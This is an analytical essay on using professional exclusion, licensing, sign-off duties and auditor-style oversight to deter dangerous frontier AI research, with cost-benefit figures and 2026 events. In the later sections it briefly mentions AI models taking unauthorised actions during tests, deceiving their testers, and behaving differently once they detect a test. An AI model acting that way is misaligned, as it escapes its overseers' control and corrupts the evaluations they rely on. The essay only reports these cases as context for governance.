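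With the settings the chairs chose, Pangram scored only seven of ten papers generated entirely by ChatGPT above the threshold for automatic rejection. It gave none of 159 papers from before ChatGPT's release a score of 50% or more, which suggests that it seldom flags human-written text. But the chairs tested how it handles different uses of AI, such as copy-editing and translation, on only ten samples of text. A safety test would also make mistakes, and would cost much more to run. A lab could also pass every required test and then do something dangerous that no test covered. But the psychologists' 2015 ban, which was also easy to apply, achieved more than their earlier rule against cruel techniques.

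### The ACM's complaints procedure

A computing society can in principle consider a member's whole career rather than a single paper. The ACM, which has more than 100,000 members, adopted its first code of ethics in 1966 and last updated it in 2018. Members should avoid harm and take extraordinary care over the risks of machine learning systems, according to the code. These provisions cover dangerous AI research far more directly than anything in the NeurIPS code, but no more precisely.

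Anyone can complain to the ACM that a member has violated its code. Under the procedure the ACM used in 2022, a complainant normally had to write within 180 days of the violation. The chair of the ethics committee decided whether the complaint was within the procedure's scope, and staff or committee members then interviewed people and read documents. Penalties ranged from a letter of admonishment to a publishing ban or expulsion. If the member objected, the case went to a panel of three or to the ACM's governing council, where three-quarters of all the members had to find a violation more likely than not. The ACM revised the procedure in March 2024, and appeals now go to a separate committee instead of the president.

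Parts of the ACM's 2022 procedure would have suited a frontier lab. Complaints were due within 180 days, but outsiders may not hear of a training run until long after that, and the chair could accept late complaints but didn't have to. The ACM could also decline a complaint if another organisation had "a more substantial interest", and an employer would have a good claim to be that organisation. New York and the psychologists' association had similarly spent years waiting for each other to act.

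The ACM receives five to ten complaints a year under its code of ethics, according to its *Disclosure Committee Report* (2023). The report's text puts the number it can investigate at two to five, but its table gives five to ten investigations. Even if all ten led to penalties, the rate would be 0.1 penalties per 1,000 members, an eighth of the rate at which medical boards take serious action against doctors. The table's example of a violation is a conflict of interest at another body's conference.

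The ACM publishes detailed statistics only for offences connected with its publications. According to its *Ethics and Plagiarism Update*, it received 376 such complaints in the fiscal years 2017 to 2025. It dismissed 95, upheld 115 and rejected 68 after an investigation, and 98 were still unresolved. Resolved cases took an average of 7.7 months. Of the 82 complaints in fiscal 2025, 62 concerned authorship, which includes plagiarism, and 14 concerned peer review; no category covers research that could harm the public.

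Some penalties are long. One person who added citations of their own work to other authors' papers got a 25-year ban from contributing to any ACM publication or conference, and another got ten years. Their scheme affected more than 100 papers. In a different case, a professor got a one-year ban because students submitted a paper with invented references that he hadn't checked.

The ACM tells few people about its sanctions. It expelled one member after a long investigation into scientific misconduct, which also uncovered a ring of reviewers who were helping each other's papers. It publicly named only one member of the ring and entered the others in a confidential database. Conference organisers check this database before giving anyone a role. In its first year they made close to 400,000 queries and found nobody attempting something a sanction prohibited. The ACM took this as good evidence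 that people comply voluntarily, but one would expect the same result if the ACM had barred very few people.

A draft policy in 2023 proposed telling more people, such as conference leaders and sometimes employers. The ACM's lawyers warned that "the risk of a defamation claim is significant". The ACM also favoured secrecy because it wanted most violators to learn from their mistakes and come back. It had seen rumours of an investigation damage careers, and had seen colleagues shun offenders well beyond the official penalty. So informal punishment may deter people even when the formal penalty is secret, but rumours also harm people whom the ACM later clears.

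Industry doesn't control the ACM's ethics committee. According to Wolf's *Annual Report of the Committee on Professional Ethics*, only four of its 21 members worked in industry in mid-2024. The committee was also looking into how the code might apply to people who aren't members. Currently, a lab researcher who doesn't want the ACM to judge her can leave, as James Mitchell left the psychologists' association.

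### The KAIST boycott

Researchers have occasionally tried to exclude a whole institution. In February 2018 KAIST, a leading South Korean university, opened a centre for military AI with the arms company Hanwha Systems. That April more than 50 AI and robotics researchers from about 30 countries signed an open letter organised by Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales. They said they would not visit KAIST, host its staff or work on projects with it until its president assured them that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control.

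KAIST's president, Sung-Chul Shin, gave the assurance within days. He said the university had no intention of developing such weapons, and the researchers called off the boycott.

The boycott was quick and public, took little effort, and got the signatories what they had asked for. It threatened every department at KAIST, so hundreds of scientists with no connection to the centre could complain to the president. L was substantial because a university depends on foreign visitors, joint papers and its reputation, and none of the signatories needed KAIST nearly as much as it needed them.

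But G was small, because KAIST could keep both the centre and Hanwha's support. If Shin was telling the truth, the boycott stopped nothing that KAIST had planned. The signatories had no right to inspect the centre to check his account, and no agreed definition of meaningful human control to check it against. The episode is fair evidence that researchers can make a university state a norm, but much weaker evidence that they can make it give up valuable work.

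### The sanctions rule that NeurIPS withdrew

In 2026 NeurIPS tried to exclude institutions because of US sanctions, not because of the safety of their research. On 23 March the conference released a handbook that barred submissions from organisations under US sanctions and linked to a government search tool, which covered far more organisations than the law required NeurIPS to exclude. The tool covered the Chinese technology companies Huawei and SMIC, according to The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers*, and the AI companies Megvii and CloudWalk, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026).

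The China Computer Federation immediately urged researchers to disengage from NeurIPS unless it changed the rule, according to Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). On 26 March the government-affiliated China Association for Science and Technology (CAST) accused the conference of bringing "political hegemony into academic exchanges", as translated in Yicai Global's *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*. CAST stopped paying for Chinese scholars to attend. It also said it would no longer count NeurIPS 2026 papers as achievements when assessing researchers for funding, according to *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics* (2026). At least six scholars publicly declined to be area chairs.

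NeurIPS apologised on 27 March, four days after releasing the handbook. NeurIPS (2026) blamed a misunderstanding between the foundation that runs the conference and its lawyers, and said it had never intended to go beyond its legal obligations. It replaced the link with one to a narrower list, but The Wire China reported that the damage lasted.

The boycott probably sped up the reversal, but NeurIPS had gone further than the law demanded, so it could back down easily and at no legal risk. If US law had required it to exclude Huawei, the organisers could not have given in, however many reviewers they lost. NeurIPS still has to exclude organisations on the narrower list. A neuroscientist at King's College London told The Transmitter (*Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*, 2026) that the conference should at least say whether it had asked the government for exemptions. Asking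 might work, since in 2004 the US Treasury reversed a ruling that would have forced journals to get its permission before editing papers from embargoed countries.

### Who depends on whom

KAIST gave way because it needed the researchers who were shunning it. NeurIPS, however, tried to exclude institutions that belonged to a research community it needed. Chinese researchers supply a large share of its papers and its thousands of reviewers, so they could hurt the conference by refusing to submit or review.

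CAST's threat was also stronger than a simple refusal to attend. A NeurIPS paper is valuable to a Chinese academic partly because funders count it, and CAST can decide not to. If employers and funders stop caring where someone publishes, a conference's power to punish him disappears with it. (The cost of CAST's decision fell mainly on Chinese researchers, who had done nothing wrong, so boycotts are no more precise than bans.)

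A conference that wanted to bar a frontier lab would face both problems. Google, for example, could stop sending papers, reviewers and money, and keep rewarding its own staff for whatever work it valued. Losing Google would certainly hurt the conference, however much or little it hurt the lab's researchers. The list of NeurIPS 2026 organisers names Google DeepMind as an employer seven times, and also includes people from Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia, IBM and Intel. Two chairs, from Microsoft and Intel, signed the call for ethics reviewers, and the full list adds a third from Princeton. NeurIPS also raises money from sponsors and exhibitors.

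None of this proves that companies soften the rules. Volunteers who work for a company can disagree with it, and they may understand the risks of its research better than an academic would. NeurIPS also requires reviewers and chairs to declare their employers so that they don't handle colleagues' papers, but that safeguard doesn't work for policy. If the organisers had to vote on whether to bar Google DeepMind, so many of them would have to recuse themselves that the conference might struggle to run.

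Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears in the list of organisers. The conference could bar those two labs with less disruption to its own staff, but probably only because they are less involved in it. A ban would also shut out their safety research, including papers that outsiders use to learn what can go wrong with the labs' models, while the labs continued their training runs.

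## What a frontier lab researcher would lose

If a leading conference did ban a frontier lab researcher for dangerous work, the ban would hurt her only through the jobs, visas and reputation that her papers would have brought her, because conferences don't pay authors. A doctor who loses his licence, by contrast, loses most of his income.

### What the labs pay

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent an average of $106,920 per month on pay for each employee, including those who aren't researchers, or about $1.28 million a year. *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) cites the latest update to the company's share prospectus for this figure.

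OpenAI's British subsidiary paid even more. McMurray reports in *OpenAI outpaid quant trading firms in London last year* that it had an average of 110 employees in 2025, 34 of them in research and development. They received an average of £2.3 million ($3 million) each, about £794,000 in wages and £1.5 million in shares. Pay at a small foreign office may not be typical of the company.

The most sought-after researchers get far more. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that competition between the labs drove some packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025. Some of the reported numbers are disputed. Meta's spokesman denied that anyone got a $100 million signing bonus and said the figure combined different kinds of pay.

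Because so much of the pay is in shares, leaving is expensive. Employees typically earn their shares over several years and give up the rest if they quit. OpenAI's staff also can't freely sell the shares they have earned until the company lists on the stock market, which it has put off until 2027. (Money doesn't hold everyone. Kabir mentions a researcher who left Meta in September after one year, despite a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion.)

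Researchers who leave one lab can easily find work at another. 宁明亮Seerning (2026), in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, a Chinese commentary on AI salaries, cites data showing that Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785. Anthropic's research staff grew by about 150%, and their median time at the company was only 0.8 years. When a staff grows by 150% in a year, at least 60% of its members are newcomers, so the median must be under a year even if nobody leaves. These are rough figures from a secondary source, but they suggest that a researcher dismissed by one lab would find others hiring.

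### How much the labs still publish

Companies appear to have lost some interest in conferences, though not in publishing. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman et al., 2026) examined 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. The share with an industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and has since fallen. But the conferences published ten times as many papers in 2024 as in 2014, so a smaller share can still mean more papers.

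*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found a similar turn in funding, with industry paying for 11% of papers at top AI conferences in 2020 and 9% in 2022. The paper suggests that companies are moving to cheaper and quicker ways of publishing. Figures for preprints, which authors post online without peer review, fit that explanation. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) reports that the number of AI preprints with only industry authors rose by about 105% from 2023 to 2024 and by another 20% in 2025.

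None of these counts separates frontier labs from the thousands of other companies that do AI research, and a preprint from a lab may leave out the method that matters most. Still, companies need conferences less than they used to, which weakens the threat of a ban. Former OpenAI staff told Transformer that it was hard to get papers past the company's own reviewers, so some lab researchers have already lost much of what a conference could take away.

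### What a conference paper is worth

A conference paper is clearly worth more to a student than to an established lab researcher, though there is no good estimate of its monetary value. Employers who have never worked with a new PhD look at her papers, and job adverts for AI researchers often ask for publications at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR. A lab hiring a senior researcher from a rival can ask people who have worked with her, and it may care most about her unpublished results.

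American visa rules produce a similar difference. The O-1A visa, for people of extraordinary ability in fields such as science, requires applicants without a major international prize to meet at least three of eight criteria. Two of these are writing scholarly articles and judging other people's work, which a student can meet by publishing and reviewing at conferences. A senior lab researcher can instead rely on her high salary and her critical role at a distinguished company, and she can still cite articles she published before a ban.

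Universities care more than anyone else about conference papers. Computer science departments treat papers at the top conferences much as other departments treat journal articles, so a long ban could ruin a student's chance of a professorship. It could also make it harder for a lab researcher to return to academia, but few are likely to be counting on that because it would mean an enormous pay cut. And a university might still want a researcher who has trained frontier models, even if she hasn't published for years.

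### A doctor, a student and a lab researcher

In the basic model, punishment deters when its probability, p, exceeds G/L, where G is the gain from doing the prohibited research and L is the loss from being punished. The amounts below are assumptions meant to be plausible, and are not taken from data.

Assume that a doctor with 20 working years left earns $350,000 a year and could earn $120,000 without a licence. Losing it would cost him $230,000 a year, or $4.6 million in total if we ignore interest. Assume also that he could make $200,000 by giving patients procedures they don't need. He is deterred if he thinks the chance of losing his licence is above about 4%.

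A doctoral student is considering a dangerous project, and the penalty is a three-year ban from the main conferences. If the ban would cut her chance of an industry research job from 50% to 20%, and such a job is worth $2 million more to her than the alternative, L is 30% of $2 million, or $600,000. If the project is more striking than a safe one and would raise her chance of the job by five percentage points, G is $100,000. She is deterred at any p above about 17%. This threshold doesn't depend on the value of the job, because a higher value raises G and L in the same proportion.

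The senior lab researcher faces the same three-year ban. Assume that it would deprive her of recognition and an easier route back to a university, which together are worth $200,000 to her. Her lab has assigned her to the project, and if she refuses, there is a 20% chance that she will lose her job and end up $2 million worse off. G is therefore $400,000, twice L, so the ban would not deter her even if she were certain to receive it.

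| Person | Penalty | G (assumed) | L (assumed) | Deterred if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Loss of licence | $200,000 | $4,600,000 | 4% |
| Doctoral student | Three-year conference ban | $100,000 | $600,000 | 17% |
| Senior lab researcher | Three-year conference ban | $400,000 | $200,000 | No value of p |

The doctor's real risk is probably above his threshold, since p is very roughly 25% for serious offences, judging by the hospital records. The student's risk is almost certainly below her threshold, because NeurIPS hardly ever rejects a paper on ethical grounds, let alone bans its author.

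The result for the lab researcher depends heavily on how her employer treats a refusal. If the lab let her move to another project and she lost only a $20,000 bonus, a 10% chance of the ban would be enough to deter her. So a profession might achieve more by reducing what researchers lose when they refuse than by increasing the penalty for agreeing.

A heavier penalty would work too. If every frontier lab refused to employ her and her income fell by $2.5 million a year for four years, L would be $10 million and she would be deterred at 4%, about the same as the doctor. But no conference or computing society can impose that penalty, and labs that agreed to impose it would risk an antitrust suit.

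### The case for stigma

Colleagues, friends and the public can add to L without a decision by any committee. Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, described how this might happen in *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI* (2023). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most mental work as well as people can. Miller expected lost jobs, sexual uses of AI and AI-assisted violence to provoke public outrage, which would make AI research a shameful career instead of a glamorous one. He expected friends and landlords to turn researchers away.

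Miller thought AI researchers would be easy to shame because they are used to admiration. Behaviour geneticists and others in controversial fields have put up with hostility for decades, and the ones who remain have thick skins. He expected most AI researchers to switch to something like cybersecurity or computer games if the stigma became strong enough. He also expected the stigma to spread to investors and to the lawyers, banks and computing suppliers that AI companies need.

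In that essay Miller predicted a backlash without saying whether it would be good, but he has since called for one. He argues that people who say the labs endanger everyone's children don't sound sincere if they won't condemn anyone who works there. He would also let lab employees redeem themselves by leaving and exposing what their employers are doing.

Miller may be right that AI researchers are sensitive to disapproval, but his point about other careers has weakened since 2023. If a cybersecurity job pays $400,000 a year (another assumption), someone on Anthropic's average pay would give up almost $900,000 a year by switching. She also probably has friends who work in AI and don't find her job shameful, and she would find contempt from strangers easier to ignore than contempt from them.

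In a reply to *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI* on the forum LessWrong, one writer predicted that outrage would not lead to limits drastic, well-aimed and global enough to slow AI much. One reason was that the outrage would mostly come from misuse of narrow AI systems, which the writer considered a minor part of the danger. This is a good objection, because a public furious about fake pornography may punish the company that made the image generator and overlook a lab that is automating its own research.

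### Whether to shun people who share the aim

Researchers in effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, may face disapproval from friends if they work at a frontier lab. Many EA members worry about AI, and some work at the labs. *Please don’t criticize EAs who “sell out” to OpenAI and Anthropic* asked members not to judge or ostracise each other over such jobs. After complaints, its author explained that the request was about people who do safety work there. The author argued that nobody knows which approach to safety will succeed, so treating lab staff as traitors divides people who want the same thing.

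Several readers disagreed. One said he would respect people less if they worked on frontier capabilities, which means making the most advanced models more capable, and he didn't want them to be members in good standing without a very good reason. Another argued that a rule against judging individuals would have protected the staff of FTX, a prominent EA donor's cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in a huge fraud. A third thought criticism was fair but wanted critics to be polite and listen to the answer.

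The exchange also showed that safety jobs are hard to define. A company can title a job "AI safety" and then assign work that mainly makes its products more profitable. If the movement shunned capabilities staff and welcomed safety staff, labs would have a reason to relabel jobs, and sincere people would find it harder to tell which ones to take.

Some AI safety advocates avoid this problem by telling engineers not to work at frontier labs. They argue that most safety work there helps the company release its next model, or gives it an excuse to, without solving the hard part of controlling AI that is smarter than people. They don't expect newcomers to change the company from inside, because senior staff make the decisions and commercial pressure changes the newcomers first. They also doubt that staying to raise the alarm would work. The lab may keep its most alarming results from junior staff,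 and a whistleblower usually gets only one chance, so she may wait too long for perfect evidence.

This case is strongest against someone who plans to join a capabilities team and hopes to be a good influence there, and weaker against a researcher who already has a senior post and information that outsiders lack.

### What it costs to hire people for work they think is wrong

Economists have studied whether employers must pay more for work that people see as immoral. In *What Price the Moral High Ground?* (1996), Robert Frank asked graduating Cornell students to choose between similar jobs with different employers. Most preferred to write advertisements for the American Cancer Society rather than Camel cigarettes, and the typical student wanted about $15,000 a year more to work for Camel. The students didn't have to act on their answers, so they may have exaggerated their scruples.

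Schneider, Brun and Weber (2020) used better evidence in *Sorting and Wage Premiums in Immoral Work*. They found that work people perceive as immoral pays more, both in labour market records and in a laboratory experiment where they could test whether the immorality caused the higher pay. In the laboratory, the people who minded acting immorally the least were the most likely to take such work.

Such a premium may burden a tobacco company or a payday lender, but a frontier lab can afford it. If stigma forced Anthropic to pay all its staff 20% more, this would cost about $1.4 billion a year at the third-quarter rate. The company took in $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Kabir, so the extra pay would be about 3% of its revenue. It also reported a net loss of $104 billion for the same period, and investors who accept such a loss are unlikely to object to another $1.4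 billion.

High pay at AI labs isn't itself evidence that researchers want compensation for a bad conscience. 宁明亮Seerning attributes it to scarcity. A failed training run can waste millions of dollars' worth of computing power and electricity, so companies bid for the few people who can prevent one, and they consider how much they would lose if a rival hired those people.

### Selecting for the careless

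The most serious objection to stigma is that it drives away the people one would most like to keep, and Schneider and colleagues' finding about who takes immoral work supports this objection. Imagine a lab with 100 researchers, 40 of whom worry about catastrophic risks. If stigma persuades half of the worried researchers and none of the others to leave, the worried share falls from 40% to 25% (20 of 80). If the lab then replaces those who left with people who don't worry, the share falls to 20%.

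The EA post said that taking a job on a capabilities team seemed morally wrong, but that it would still be better for these teams to consist of engineers who care about safety. Alper made a similar argument about doctors at executions.

Whether the loss matters depends on what the worried researchers do at the lab. If they notice when a model deceives its testers and get the lab to delay its release, losing 20 of them could be dangerous. If they do the same work as everyone else, their departure slows the lab until it replaces them. One reader who replied to the EA post had met an Anthropic developer at a party. The developer put the chance of catastrophe at 50%, worked on capabilities, and seemed to have thought little about safety. That is one anecdote, but worry clearly doesn't always lead to caution.

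### Driving the work into secrecy

Venue exclusion can also punish openness. A conference can reject a dangerous method only if someone submits it, so a researcher who describes the danger honestly is more likely to be rejected than one who leaves it out, and a lab that submits nothing can't be rejected at all.

For frontier labs this effect is probably small, because they already have strong commercial reasons to keep their methods secret. It could be larger in universities, where a student who fears a ban might drop the section of her paper on misuse. Secrecy can be useful when a method would help someone build a weapon, because fewer people can use it if the inventor keeps it to herself. It does harm when it also keeps outsiders from finding out that a lab is taking a risk. Letting authors report privately to a trusted reviewer would avoid some of that harm.

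### The resignations of autumn 2026

On 7 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He was 27 and had spent three years making models more capable, at OpenAI from 2023 and at Anthropic from May 2026, according to *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026), a Chinese summary of New York Magazine's interviews with eight former lab employees. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. His post got 159 million views, according to *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026).

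Other researchers had quit with similar warnings, but this time people who still worked at the company agreed in public. Nolan (2026) reported two of their responses in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI do what people intend), put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that the more senior employees were, the more they worried, and that companies keep building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

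An employee can say publicly that her industry may kill everyone and keep her job and her colleagues' respect. That is good for openness, but it also suggests that working on frontier AI carries little stigma inside the labs. This may be because employees who believe a less responsible company will win if theirs stops can see staying as the responsible choice.

Departing critics have sometimes risked losing shares they had already earned, as well as their salaries. According to 不懂经, companies have made staff promise not to criticise them as a condition of keeping those shares. OpenAI dropped such terms in 2024 after they became public.

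### Whether dissent has changed the labs

The best evidence that researchers can influence labs comes from those who stayed. More than 1,300 lab employees signed the July 2026 letter that called for tools to slow automated AI development. Nolan wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic then took steps to pause training, partly in response to the letter, while they investigated models that had taken unauthorised actions during tests. But OpenAI told reporters that it had started training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August.

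Curi described several changes at OpenAI. Its president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. The company supported a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, an auditing bill in California. Employees said they had helped push the company to work with lawmakers. A source close to the Trump administration complained that the researchers had "neutered" the company, which is useful evidence of their influence because it came from a critic.

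OpenAI said instead that its policy positions follow from how fast its technology is advancing. Executives were also reacting to a wider political backlash and to the safety incidents, so it is hard to say how much the researchers achieved. But an OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must take safety seriously and accept regulation to keep top researchers. If that is right, Miller correctly identified talent as a weak point for the labs. However, the pressure came from scarce employees who might leave, not from outsiders who shamed them.

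Those employees' protection has limits. On 1 October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, accusing them of mishandling sensitive information. Dent (2026) reports in *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* that the three disputed the dismissals and warned of a "chilling" effect on other staff. Whoever is right, an employer can end a researcher's job in a day, while a computing society takes months to decide a complaint.

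### Yoshua Bengio's appeal

A week after the firings, Yoshua Bengio asked lab researchers to leave. He is one of the founders of deep learning, the method behind current AI models. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) addressed the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. He admitted that, because he loved his research, he had long avoided the thought that it could do harm.

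He mainly argued that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because it can conflict with the goal of releasing the next model. He rejected the claim that the United States has to reach self-improving AI before China, and each company's claim that only it would use such AI morally. He acknowledged real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that outsiders don't have.

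Bengio asked people to leave voluntarily and wrote that he was not passing judgement on those who stay. He didn't ask conferences to ban them or universities to refuse to hire them, so this wasn't a call for professional exclusion. He offered them work at LawZero, the non-profit he founded in Montreal to build AI that is safe by design. In the basic model, an attractive job elsewhere lowers G, whereas a ban raises L.

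LawZero can't match the frontier labs on pay. The governments of Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work, and Bengio said he had a plan to secure billions more. At Anthropic's average cost per employee, $200 million would pay about 156 people for one year and leave nothing for computers. LawZero therefore has to rely on people who will take a large pay cut for a cause. According to the selection objection, these are the people the labs most need to keep. Bengio would answer that they aren't achieving enough at the labs.

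By early December, no one had publicly reported a wave of departures in response to the appeal, but a researcher who decided in October to leave might have been waiting for her next block of shares. The figures on hiring and pay mostly describe the months before the appeal, so they can't show whether it made recruitment harder.

The labs may not always need these researchers as much as they do now. 宁明亮Seerning argues that people earn the extra pay because they work at the bottleneck, and that it disappears when the bottleneck moves. Coxon told New York Magazine that people still have to give the models research ideas and direction, but he feared they would lose control of that process. If AI systems take over most of the research, a lab could lose half its researchers and carry on.

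## Licences, sign-off and auditors as ways to reach companies

A law could shut a researcher out of every frontier lab, which no conference can do. It could forbid companies from employing her without a licence, or from training or releasing a model until a licensed person or an outside auditor has approved it. In all of these designs, the company needs the cooperation of someone whose career a professional body can end.

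### A licence to build AI

Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, has made the fullest case for licensing, in *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025). She thinks that governments know too little about AI to regulate its design and that people it harms rarely win in court. Engineers know what is going wrong inside a company and how to fix it, so she would make AI engineering a profession.

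She starts with engineers' training. Universities already teach AI through fairly similar courses, but very few degrees require any study of safety, security or ethics. Congress would then create a federal licensing board with lay members as well as engineers. The board would decide what counts as AI engineering (training a model would count, though collecting the data might not), and anyone doing that work on a commercial product would need a licence.

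The board and the professional associations would also write standards far more detailed than the ACM's code. Sharma's model for these standards is the manual psychiatrists use to diagnose mental disorders, which took thousands of experts six years to produce. A tribunal could fine an engineer who broke the standards, restrict her to certain kinds of work or revoke her licence.

The last part is malpractice liability. In an ordinary negligence case, a jury asks whether the defendant took reasonable care, and it can decide that a whole industry didn't. In a malpractice case, the court compares a professional's conduct with what competent members of her profession customarily do. Sharma argues that courts won't apply this standard to AI engineers until the job requires a licence. People harmed by a product could then sue the engineer even if they had never dealt with her. Her employer would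 probably pay for her insurance, which would give it a reason not to ask her to do anything reckless.

Sharma expects these measures to strengthen engineers against their employers. She writes that if the profession decided nobody should release the weights of highly capable models, Meta could not force its staff to do it. Strümke and colleagues want licences for the same reason, and would require one for everyone who develops medium- or high-risk AI systems. This would fix the weakness in their argument about refusing safely, because a physicist hired as a replacement would need a licence too. They have little faith in the milder proposal of placing ethicists in development teams, because a company can also fire the ethicists it employs.

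A mandatory licence would make the senior lab researcher much easier to deter. If the lab couldn't easily replace her, her chance of losing $2 million by refusing might fall from 20% to 2%, which would reduce G from $400,000 to $40,000. If losing her licence shut her out of every frontier lab and cost her $10 million, as in the earlier example, she would be deterred at any p above 0.4%.

Sharma's licence would not cover people working in research labs or on open-source projects. She separates the practice of AI engineering from the science, just as a doctor who studies a new treatment in a laboratory is not practising medicine. In an interview with Fordham, she used this distinction to respond to the complaint that licensing would discourage innovation. She sees innovation as closer to discovery than to selling things, so she is content if fewer products reach the market as long as research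 stays free.

Sharma's definition suits concerns about shoddy products. One of her main examples is the hundreds of AI tools that developers rushed out during the pandemic, which turned out to be useless or worse. But the definition doesn't cover research that never leads to a sale. A frontier lab could train a model, put it to work designing its successor and sell nothing for months, and nobody there would have practised AI engineering as Sharma defines it. Some states' engineering laws have the same gap. To reach dangerous research, a licence would have to cover training itself, above some level of capability, whether or not the company planned to sell the result.

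### Whether there are standards to enforce

Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, counted at least 84 sets of AI principles and found that they had come to resemble those of medical ethics. He doubted that they would work as well as in medicine, which has four things AI development lacks: common aims and duties to the people it serves, a professional history with its own norms, proven methods for turning principles into practice, and strong legal and professional accountability.

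Strümke and colleagues accept the difficulties but reply that critics treat them as fixed, when a licensing law could create duties and accountability that don't exist now. The history of medicine supports this view. Sharma notes that perhaps half of Harvard's medical students in the mid-nineteenth century could not write, and that American doctors became a respectable profession only after a wave of malpractice suits pushed them to change.

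No statute can supply the proven methods, though, so Choi (2024), in *AI Malpractice*, would start with strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm its system does, however careful it was. Courts would later move to a malpractice standard for matters that call for judgement and on which experts still disagree. Sharma replies that an immature field needs a profession to help it mature. Doctors prescribe drugs without always knowing why they work, and a standard can forbid the worst practices long before experts agree on which are best.

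Sharma is right about the worst practices, such as faking a test result. Her malpractice standard is harder to defend because it is based on custom, and a handful of companies set the custom in frontier AI. In 1928 two American tugs lost their coal barges in a gale. They had missed the weather warnings because they had no working radios, but hardly any other tug owners supplied radios either. An appeal court still held the owner liable in 1932, since "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" behind the available technology. Under a malpractice standard, the court would have had to give much more weight to what other tug owners did. If every frontier lab let its models run experiments unsupervised, an engineer sued over such an experiment could say that she had done what competent engineers do. Sharma rightly counts this deference as a benefit to engineers.

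### One person's signature

A narrower law would license only the person who approves the work. Sharma borrows the idea from civil engineering. After the Kansas City walkways fell, a committee of the American Society of Civil Engineers held that the engineer who seals a design is responsible for every part of it, including parts someone else drew. She suggests that whoever gives final approval to an AI product should be responsible for everything from the choice of data to the safety testing.

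The drug industry in the European Union already works this way. Every manufacturer must have a "qualified person", with a prescribed education and practical experience, who must certify each batch of medicine before it can be sold. The qualified person usually works for the company, but national authorities can suspend them.

For AI, the law would need one signature before a large training run starts and another before staff use the model, because a rule about releases would miss models that a company uses only internally. It would then be simple to reach someone responsible, because each model would have one named signatory. Detecting violations would also be partly simple, because a signature either exists or it doesn't. The offence would be easy to define as signing without having seen the required tests, or signing a statement the signatory knew to be false.

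It is less clear what the signer would be certifying. A chemist can measure whether a batch of tablets meets its specification, but nobody has a comparable specification for a model that may behave differently once it detects a test. The signer would also depend on hundreds of colleagues for information, and the gas explosions in the Merrimack Valley showed the danger of drawing up plans without seeing the maps. She would need a legal right to see every result and to order more tests.

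Companies would also choose their own signers. A lab could appoint someone a year from retirement, who would have almost nothing to lose, or keep asking people until someone agreed to sign. American securities law partly addresses the second problem. A listed company that changes its auditor must announce it within four business days and disclose any recent disagreements over the accounts, and the departing auditor states in a public letter whether the announcement is accurate. A similar rule for AI would let outsiders see when someone had refused to sign, which might do as much good as the threat of losing a licence.

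### Holding senior managers responsible

The person who signs off may not be the one who decides. A British parliamentary commission concluded in 2013 that top bank executives had escaped blame for failures by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers Regime, which began in March 2016.

A bank can't appoint anyone to a listed senior post until the regulators approve. Each senior manager has a written statement of her responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in her area, the regulators can fine her or ban her from such posts, provided they show she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Parliament originally wanted managers to prove they had taken such steps, but dropped this requirement before it took effect. For less senior staff who could do serious harm, the bank itself must certify every year that they are fit for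 their jobs. It must also ask previous employers for references covering six years, which makes it harder to hide a bad record.

The regime has produced few penalties, but one was for the kind of failure that might happen at an AI company. In April 2018 TSB, a British bank, moved its customers to a new computer system that didn't work properly, and up to 1.9 million people couldn't get into their accounts. In 2023 a regulator fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not making sure that the main supplier was ready. The average employee of OpenAI's British subsidiary earned that much in about 13 days in 2025. A fine of that size wouldn't deter anyone at a frontier lab, though a ban on running one might.

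The "reasonable steps" standard is vague but workable, because a regulator can ask what the manager read, whom she consulted and what she did about the answer. The regime also targets the people who could have stopped the project, and it weakens their best excuse. But its reach is limited. British regulators can vet a bank's managers because a bank needs their permission to open, while no American frontier lab needs permission to operate. If only some countries adopted such a regime, a company could move the decision to an executive in a country without one.

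### Barring auditors

The longest-running version of this approach applies to American accountants. The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, collapsed in 2002. That year Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to supervise the firms that audit listed companies.

The PCAOB comes close to meeting all six conditions. Any firm, including a foreign one, must register with the board before it can audit a company listed in the United States. Detailed auditing standards define the offences. Inspectors review files every year at firms with more than 100 US-listed clients, and at least once every three years at smaller firms, so nobody has to complain first. The board can cancel a firm's registration or bar a person for life. On paper, a barred accountant also can't take an accounting or financial management job at a listed company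 without permission.

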